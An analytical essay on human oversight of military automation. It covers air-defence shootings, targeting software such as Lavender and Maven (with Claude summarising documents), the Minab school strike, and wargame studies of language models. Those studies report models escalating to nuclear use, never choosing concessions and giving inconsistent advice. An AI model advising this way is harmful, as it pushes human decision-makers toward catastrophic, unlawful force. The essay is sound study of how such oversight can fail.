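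The ship had detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but Crist estimated that he had less than one minute to decide. During that time he was also fighting Iranian gunboats and dealing with a jammed gun. One officer stood up and told him the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. A time budget for a real crew therefore has to allow for everything else the crew is doing. On the frigate USS Sides, the captain judged the same aircraft harmless, and several of his crew saw it climbing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the airliner was not flying towards the Sides.

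Crowe later recommended investigating a display that would show whether a contact was ascending or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both this accident and the Patriot shootings partly to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. According to Hawley, the Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most testing until a system is nearly complete, so by the time real operators show that a display misleads them, there is rarely time or money to redesign it.

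### Why monitors lose vigilance and skill

After the 2003 shootings, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to "establish vigilance at the proper time" in a job that consisted of 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and one minute of panic. In the war, about 60 Patriot units served for roughly 30 days and made eleven engagements, including the two mistaken ones. At that rate, if one unit handled each engagement, the average unit would have waited more than five months for an engagement.

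People are bad at this kind of waiting. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour. A Patriot shift lasts much longer, and the event the operators are watching for may never come.

Monitors also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is around them and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has been guiding each engagement already knows which aircraft are due back and which track has been behaving oddly, but a monitor has to work this out after the alert, when there is little time left. Endsley and Kiris's experiment fits this account, since people who had worked under full automation coped worst when it failed.

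Skill fades more slowly. Monitors seldom practise the actions they would need in an emergency, yet they may need to understand the system better than a manual operator would, because they have to recognise when its logic doesn't fit the situation. According to Hawley, the Army instead cut the training and experience of Patriot crews after the 1991 war and certified them largely on drills they could perform by rote. He had warned about overreliance on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootings later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

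The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added cases like those of 2003 to their training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in trials of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Cowen and Williams recommend regular simulated emergencies to keep operators alert. Such drills probably help with familiar failures, but it is hard to rehearse the extreme situations where a crew's intervention matters most.

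The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's main actions. Hawley supports human control but doubts that people can reliably exercise it by monitoring a complex automated system. In his experience, developers claimed to have achieved "positive human control" when they had little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He calls a system with an inadequately trained crew a "de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in. The two positions are compatible if the extra control comes with new displays and much longer training. Otherwise, operators would approve more of the system's actions without exercising much more judgement.

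Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs checking, though that experience is hard to get with a weapon that fires twice a year. He doesn't conclude that crews should approve every shot. Many ballistic missiles arriving at once would overwhelm them, and a crew that trusted the automation too little could lose the base.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

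The same shortage of attention arises when one operator supervises several slower machines. Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate the largest manageable number, called the fan-out, with a simple formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can fly for 60 seconds by itself and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others before returning to the first. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

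This assumes that the operator can begin each interaction at once, but a drone may have to wait while she deals with another or works out what the waiting drone has been doing. If waiting adds 15 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1, or three. It could be lower still when several drones need help at the same moment, since the formula is based on evenly spaced requests.

Neglect time can also be misleading. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat with seaweed around its propeller. The software increases engine power to hold the boat's speed, so the boat seems to need no attention until it reaches a limit and suddenly fails. They want the display to show how much the software is compensating, so that the operator can step in earlier. This would help her catch faults, but it would give her more to read and could lengthen each interaction.

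For armed vehicles, the main weakness of fan-out is that it rises when operators rush. An operator who cuts each interaction from 15 seconds to 5 raises her fan-out from five to thirteen, even if she does it by approving whatever appears. If she took two minutes to examine each possible target, her fan-out would be 1.5, which in practice means one vehicle. A high fan-out therefore does not show good judgement, and a commander who used it to set staffing levels could leave operators too little time to judge well.

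One person can supervise more drones than the limit allows by instructing them in groups. If twenty drones can share a task and avoid one another, they count as one vehicle in the formula, so an operator who can handle five vehicles could supervise a hundred drones. This works for searching an area or moving to a new position, because the operator needs to know only how each group is doing. Decisions about targets are harder to group because each target needs its own check. If each of the hundred drones finds one possible target an hour and a proper check takes two minutes, the checks take 200 minutes, which is more than three people could do in that hour without a break. Giving the whole swarm a single order to attack would save that time, but only because nobody would check the individual targets.

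### When to set limits in advance

The moral case for judgement before activation depends partly on whether such judgement can prevent mistakes that a late veto does not. In all three shootings, an earlier decision could have made the last few seconds less critical. The table includes changes the inquiries recommended and others that follow from what went wrong.

| Shooting | Late intervention that might have worked | Earlier decision that might have worked |
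|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Wait until the computer reclassifies the track | Narrower missile criteria, and return routes that avoid the batteries |
| F-18, 2003 | Abort the interceptor in flight | Separate controls for preparing a launcher and allowing it to fire |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Look at the altitude readout | A display of climb or descent, and a second officer to confirm critical reports |

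In the clearest case, the Tornado, the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Officers could have spent weeks before the war tightening them, with help from intelligence reports and engineers. The tighter criteria would then have applied to every track without using any of the minute the crew had.

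The case also shows how limits set in advance can fail, because nobody had properly fitted Patriot's limits to the war it was in. A commander who accepts the factory settings has exercised no more judgement than an operator who accepts every alert. An inspector could check whether the settings suit the conflict by asking engineers to run recorded flights of friendly aircraft through the system's classification criteria, including descents towards their bases with the IFF switched off, and count how many the computer would label as missiles. The engineers would also have to run recordings of real missiles, since criteria that are too narrow would let some through.

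A late decision is more useful when the operator has enough time and a separate source of information. With 42 seconds and a radio link to air traffic control, she may be able to find out that a track is an airliner with a broken transmitter, which a limit set in advance could not have taken into account. But requiring a late decision can also leave too little time to fire. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force let Patriot fire only with specific authorisation from its own controllers. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule largely removed Patriot from the fighting. No more missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

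A crew with only four seconds per missile can still decide whether the battery should be in automatic mode, and that decision matters more than any single veto. The crew has more time for it because it depends on things that change over minutes or hours, such as warnings of a mass attack, the state of the communications links and the number of friendly aircraft nearby. If the crew learns that forty friendly aircraft will soon return through its sector, it can switch to semi-automatic mode before the first one appears on the radar.

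## Human review in AI-assisted targeting

A staff that plans air strikes usually has more time than an air-defence crew, because many of its targets, such as barracks, stay in place. It runs short of time mainly when commanders want many targets at once. Software can now propose targets much faster than analysts used to, but people still have to check them.

### From data to a nomination

A nomination is a proposal to attack a particular person, object or place. Suppose a drone films a walled yard. Vision software compares the shapes in the video with labelled examples from its training, draws a box around one shape and labels it "rocket launcher", with a score of 0.83. The score reflects how closely the shape resembles the launchers in the training data, which is not necessarily the chance that the object is a launcher. A water tanker with a long pipe on top might score just as high.

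The software then searches its other data on the same place. It may find an intercepted radio call from a nearby street and an old report describing the yard as a depot. It ranks the yard against the commander's priorities, compares it with the no-strike list and suggests a weapon. The reviewer may receive all of this on one screen, with an image, a label, coordinates, a summary of the reports and an estimate of civilian harm.

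Software that nominates people as targets needs data other than their appearance, because a fighter out of uniform looks like anyone else. It can score people on how closely their phone contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters. A teacher who runs a group chat for his pupils' fathers could get a high score if several of the fathers are fighters.

The reviewer can question what is on the screen, but she cannot see vehicles the software left out or a warning in a database it does not search. Three supporting reports look like strong evidence, but two of them may have copied the first. Dates can also mislead, because last week's update to a record may have corrected only a spelling and left a ten-year-old judgement about what the building is for.

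The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* comments on a study of such tools that the organisation commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. He argues that when software merges many steps into one output, the remaining person can only approve or reject the plan, whereas people used to take part in each step and could object to it. The reviewer has to make a single judgement about whether to rely on the system, and that judgement gets harder as the system takes over more steps.

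### The arithmetic of review

If software nominates 1,000 targets a day and each gets 20 minutes of review, the reviews take about 333 hours, enough to occupy 42 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours. The last column of the table is a rough guess at what a reviewer could do in the time available.

| Time per nomination | Total for 1,000 | People on eight-hour shifts | What a reviewer might manage |
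|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | Read the label and glance at the image |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 11 | Compare a current image with an old one and search a public map |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 42 | Also open the original reports and see whether they are independent |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 250 | Also request new images or consult someone who knows the area |

A staff could save time by thoroughly reviewing only the doubtful cases. If 900 nominations got 20 seconds each and 100 got an hour each, the work would take 105 hours, or 14 people. But this depends on picking the right 100. A building that has been in the database for years with a high-confidence label would probably be among the 900, even if the label were wrong.

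The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. That is about 342 targets a day, which 15 people could review if they spent 20 minutes on each target. This is a small team for a command that can carry out so many strikes. Training enough reviewers who know the region would take longer than hiring them, but a shortage of people is a weak excuse for reviewing targets in seconds.

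### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's armed forces have used two controversial targeting tools in Gaza. Gospel nominates buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Much of the public account of Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose testimony +972 Magazine published in April 2024. They said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

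At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, compared with more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Checking a target's sex would catch few mistakes, because most of the civilians that targeting software mistakes for fighters are likely to be men.

The army rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The accounts are partly about different things, since the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. A rule can require an independent examination even if officers routinely finish it in 20 seconds. Logs of how long officers spent and which files they opened would show which account is more accurate.

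Kahn and colleagues conclude in a footnote that the early reports of reviewers having only seconds were likely incorrect, citing an account that Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post published later in 2024. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They do not examine the controversy further, so the footnote is a reason to doubt the 20-second figure but does not refute the officers' testimony.

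If they are right, the important human decision was where to set the threshold, the score above which the software marks someone as a target. Suppose that at a high threshold it marks 1,000 people, of whom 900 are fighters. The commander lowers the threshold to get more targets, and the software now marks 4,000 people, of whom 1,600 are fighters. The list has 700 more fighters, and the number of civilians on it has risen from 100 to 2,400.

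Even if careful reviewers removed half of the civilians, 1,200 would remain, twelve times as many as the high threshold would have let through without review. By lowering the threshold, a commander can therefore add more civilians to the targets than reviewers can remove, and each reviewer may see little difference on screen.

### The Maven Smart System

The American software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon AI programme called Project Maven. In February 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, disclosed that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

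Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes staff planning a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in one program, which can suggest and rank targets and propose munitions. Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for the program. A summary saves the reviewer time, but if it omits a sentence that casts doubt on the target, the reviewer can find it only by opening the original.

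The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, write that about 20 people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The two claims may describe the same saving, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

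The comparison does not show how many wrong targets each group would have approved. Many of the 2,000 presumably did routine work that software does better, such as copying coordinates from one system to another. But some may have noticed things outside their job, such as a playground at a site listed as a depot. If nobody assigns the remaining 20 to look for such things, cutting the staff could remove a safeguard.

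Maven's image recognition was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated after the war with Iran began. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer software may do much better. The Ukrainian drone companies that Military Times interviewed all leave the final decision to strike to an operator. An operator who watches live video can check the target herself and may see a child walk into the yard, whereas an officer who approves coordinates from a database may have no independent evidence.

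Centcom reportedly used Maven extensively in the war with Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, according to Kahn and colleagues. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts may differ partly in wording, because a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

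### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk, a cruise missile that Iran does not have. By 11 March, the New York Times reported, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame or published the investigation's findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

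The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite images from 2017 showed walls and entrances separating the school from the base, and that images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. Others reviewed the building in later years, but nobody updated the main database.

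A reviewer in February 2026 could not have found the analyst's note in the targeting database, but she could have found the school by other means. It had a colourful website and had been online for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*), and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

Early reports played down the role of AI. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They thought the base was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new images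 of it, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

In September, Bloomberg News published a fuller account from unnamed officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays that account, some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The order for an overwhelming assault had also left less time to finalise targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map civilian surroundings and look for less dangerous ways to strike, and none of their members reviewed the site.

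Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned, or that Maven or Claude chose the school. The September account is compatible with this, because users can wrongly assume that a tool has checked a target even when the tool worked as designed and had no part in choosing the target.

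Relying on that assumption would be close to an error of omission. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If so, the platform did warn staff, and the problem was haste rather than too much trust in software. Both accounts could be true if different staff used different systems, or if the alerts only marked records as old and people relied on Maven to find contradictions.

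Staff who trusted Maven to find stale records need to learn what it does not check, but those who dismissed warnings to save time probably knew this already. They would need either more time or a rule that blocks a nomination until someone has looked at a recent image.

Haste cannot fully explain the error, because the target had been on file for years. If anyone had compared images after 2017, they might have found the error well before the war. Even on the last day, 11 people would have been enough to compare images for 1,000 targets at five minutes each.

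Human Rights Watch (2026) says the strike violated the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school, because the military failed in its duty to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike in Lamerd. The White House responded by criticising the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. Neither finding depends on whether AI contributed, because the attacker must verify a target whatever software its staff use.

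The Pentagon's own findings could settle more of this. In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still going on. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December 2026. Until it does, overreliance on Maven remains a plausible contributing cause, but the evidence for it comes mainly from unnamed officials.

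### How approval can mean little

Someone presumably approved the attack at Minab, as the rules required. That person could have stopped it, but an approver has little reason to stop an attack when the database lists a base, the map label matches and the coordinates are valid. The decisions that mattered most came earlier, when analysts classified the site, others left two databases unconnected and officials cut the teams that might have looked at the surroundings.

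A commander who sets the pace of strikes also decides how long reviewers can spend on each target, even if the order doesn't mention review. If a general orders 1,000 strikes by the next morning and ten people share the checking on eight-hour shifts, they have less than five minutes per target. A reviewer who takes 20 minutes falls behind, and one who rejects half of her 100 nominations leaves the general 50 targets short. She can do either, but she would be working against the order. Even at this pace, a log would record 1,000 human approvals, and Admiral Cooper's statement about final authority would still be true.

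The ICRC argues that users must be able to scrutinise the information independently and to disregard the software's output. It also thinks a legal assessment based on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the duty to consider information from all available sources. Under this legal standard, an approval could be inappropriate even when the target turned out to be a real barracks, if the officer had no adequate basis for believing it was one.

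### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to judge

Defenders of these tools reasonably reply that if software does in five minutes what took analysts hours, staff can spend the saved time on checking. Software can also read more than any analyst. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. In the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, targeting experts hoped that automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for people to examine.

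There is some evidence for this. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many anomalies the tools missed or how many false alarms they raised. The tools could also make reviewers less careful, because staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence even without them will now expect it more.

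Whether the time saved by software is used for judgement depends on how many targets the commander wants. Suppose 50 people work eight hours each, or 400 hours a day in total. Each target takes 3 hours and 40 minutes to prepare and 20 minutes to review, so they can handle 100 targets a day. Software then cuts the preparation to five minutes per target.

| Targets per day | Preparation per target | Time left to review each |
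|---|---|---|
| 100, without the software | 3 hours 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 5 minutes | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| 960 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2,000 | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 4,000 | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

The software gives this staff a great deal of time. A commander who keeps to 100 targets could have each one examined for half a working day. He could instead order 960 strikes and still allow 20 minutes for each target, but each additional target would shorten the review further. If the claim about the 18th Airborne Corps also led him to cut the staff from 50 to 20, each of the 960 targets would get five minutes.

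At the start of the war with Iran, the time saved seems to have gone mostly into more targets. The work on target lists shrank from hours to minutes, strikes passed 1,000 in a day, and the civilian-harm teams were smaller than before. This evidence comes from one campaign, whose first day was about three times as busy as its average day. A slower operation might use the same software very differently. The ICRC notes that armed forces themselves have recognised "tactical patience", a deliberate reduction in tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

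Records from several operations would help to decide between the two views if they showed how long people spent preparing and reviewing each target before and after the software arrived, and whether reviewers opened recent images and original reports. The defenders would be right about those operations if preparation got faster, review took at least as long as before, and more out-of-date targets came off the list. The critics would be right if review time fell in step with preparation time.

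A trial could test the software more directly. Two teams of equal size could check the same list of old targets by the same deadline, with only one team using the software. The list would include some sites that have since become schools or clinics, and comparing how many of these each team found would show whether the software helps people check targets. But a trial with a fixed list would not account for the commander, who in a war can respond to a faster staff by making the list longer.

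## Comparing machine and expert choices in crises

Nobody knows which choice in a crisis between states would have turned out best, so researchers can't check a machine's choice against a known answer, as they can when they test whether targeting software recognizes a school. One alternative is to give the same crisis to a machine and to human experts and compare their choices. Most of these studies test large language models such as Claude.

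### How the comparison works

Researchers write a scenario and list the actions players may take, which can range from talks to nuclear strikes. They give the scenario and the list to many experts and to a language model, which they run many times because its answers to the same question can vary. Then they compare how often the experts and the model chose each action.

Suppose 50 expert teams and two models face a standoff at sea with three options. The last column shows how often each would make the same choice as an expert team picked at random.

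| | Talk | Threaten force | Use force | Agreement with a random expert team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert teams | 50% | 40% | 10% | 41% |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 40% | 10% | 42% |

Model A agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other, yet half of the experts chose answers that model A never gives. A comparison of the full distributions reveals this mismatch. One simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the experts' shares for each answer, which is 50 percentage points for model A and zero for model B. An agreement rate means little unless readers also know how often the experts agreed among themselves.

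### Wargames with earlier models

The best-known direct comparison is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national-security experts, playing in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) that played the same game separately. Players advised the American president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted a US carrier group near Taiwan. In the first move, they recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

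GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could have missed a fairly large one. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the new weapon for automated targeting.

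The models' reasoning looked less human than their choices. Each model wrote an imaginary discussion among six advisers, who rarely disagreed. When the researchers described all six as strict pacifists, or all six as aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices did not change significantly.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with no human players. Eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same model, chose from 27 actions on each of 14 turns. Each game began either in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated in some way, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study is good evidence that these models were hard to predict, but it cannot show whether experts would have escalated less.

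### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with both sides moving at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to simulate accidents.

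| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only when accidents escalated the less extreme nuclear actions it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Eight of the 30 available actions involved some concession, but no model chose any of them, even when losing.

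Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline (probably one of six) and in all of its games with one (probably eight of eight). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

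Accounts of the study use 95% for two different results. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* uses it for nuclear threats, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for the share of games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (20 of 21). Both can be right, and the second fits Payne's description of nuclear use as "near-universal", quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

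AI players escalated far less in a different game, a border dispute between two nuclear powers, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). They avoided war even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and began to use nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the goals of the game may cause escalation, whatever the model's own tendencies. However, they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson acknowledge that they do not know which difference between the games mattered.

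In the largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from American and Chinese developers for advice on single decisions in 151 scenarios. They changed the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation, and the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear force, but fewer than 2% recommended using it.

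These models look much more restrained than Payne's, partly because the two studies count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 28% of games of that length. The rest of the gap may arise because Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns in a game that one side had to win.

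Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency would be dangerous in an adviser, because an officer who already wants to make a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommends one. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of hearing it at least once.

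### What agreement with experts can show

A model can differ from the average expert and still be within the range of what experts choose. Lamparth and colleagues designed their game to have no best action. Jensen and colleagues did not collect expert answers, partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a wide range of people. Without those answers, nobody can say whether experts would have contradicted themselves less often than the models did.

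The choice of human comparison group also matters. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with business students in four simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17% to 33% of the time, close to the second-round figures. But only one group of students seems to have played each role, so it is unclear whether two student groups would have agreed with each other much more often.

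Experts in a game also know that nobody will die. League and Dawson think that games push people towards action more than reality does, so a model that matches experts in a game may not match what they would do in a real crisis. The comparison can also be unequal because models may be told that their actions will have real consequences, as Rivera and colleagues told theirs.

Some researchers have used other human standards. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices in a dispute over Greenland with how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Those governments faced real stakes, but researchers cannot rerun the disputes. None ended in nuclear war, so the record cannot show which choices would lead to one. In the exercise described in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés played against an AI version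 of Russia, and they and outside specialists assessed how plausible it was. This is a sensible way to test a practice opponent, but an AI that imitates Russia convincingly could still give bad advice.

Small changes to the prompt can also alter the result. GPT-3.5 recommended firing on the Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalation. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, nuclear answers averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding by Touchent that is harder to justify: some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An armed force would therefore need to test the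 exact tool it plans to use, with its own instructions and documents.

Even perfect agreement between a model and experts would not show that their choice was right. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the new weapon was accurate and others that it was not, but the experts' recommendations did not differ significantly. Either the study had too few teams to detect an effect, or the experts paid too little attention to a fact that should have mattered. In the second case, a model that gave accuracy proper weight would score lower for agreement than one that repeated the experts' mistake. Experts have made similar errors in real crises. In 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on Cuba, without knowing that Soviet forces there had tactical nuclear weapons.

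Agreement with experts is thus a weak measure of performance, and it does not show that a choice is legal or moral, because most of the experts could favour an unlawful strike. A large disagreement is still a good reason to examine the model's reasoning. Researchers can also run two tests without experts. They can test for tracking, for instance by changing the weapon's stated accuracy, or they can repeat the same question unchanged. If only one option is acceptable, a model that gives two different answers must be wrong at least once, even if nobody knows which answer is correct. But consistency alone proves little. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

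None of this measures the judgement of the person who receives the advice. In a War on the Rocks essay (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie object to calling games between AI models "wargaming" because they see wargaming as a way to study how people think. They think researchers can learn about the models from such games, but little about a nuclear conflict that humans control.

### Commitments on nuclear weapons

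According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them.

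The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) makes a broader demand. This non-binding resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. People often count the sensors and links that warn of an attack as part of these systems. When a General Assembly committee voted on the text, 118 states supported it, 9 opposed it and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives the count as 115 to 8.

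The resolution's opponents included the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. A vote against the resolution suggests that these governments are more willing to promise that a human will make the decision than to accept outside rules on the systems behind it, though it does not withdraw an earlier pledge.

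It is easier to write a rule for the final decision than for warning and advice, because a known person makes the final decision at a particular moment. Warning and advice involve many people and machines over minutes or years, and computers have long processed radar and satellite signals, so it is hard to say when software has contributed too much. The 2022 pledge covers informing the decision, but it does not define which actions are "critical" or how much human involvement is enough.

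Suppose warning software reports forty incoming missiles when there are none. A language model summarises the report and drafts four options, three of them nuclear. An officer forwards the summary and options to the president, who has ten minutes to decide and chooses one of the four. Her government has kept its 2024 promise because she made the decision herself, and it could claim to have kept its 2022 pledge because the officer was involved. But the false report and the model's choice of options may have determined her decision, especially if automation bias and lack of time kept her from questioning them. If the model avoided concessions as consistently as those in Payne's games, she may never have seen an option that would have ended the crisis peacefully.

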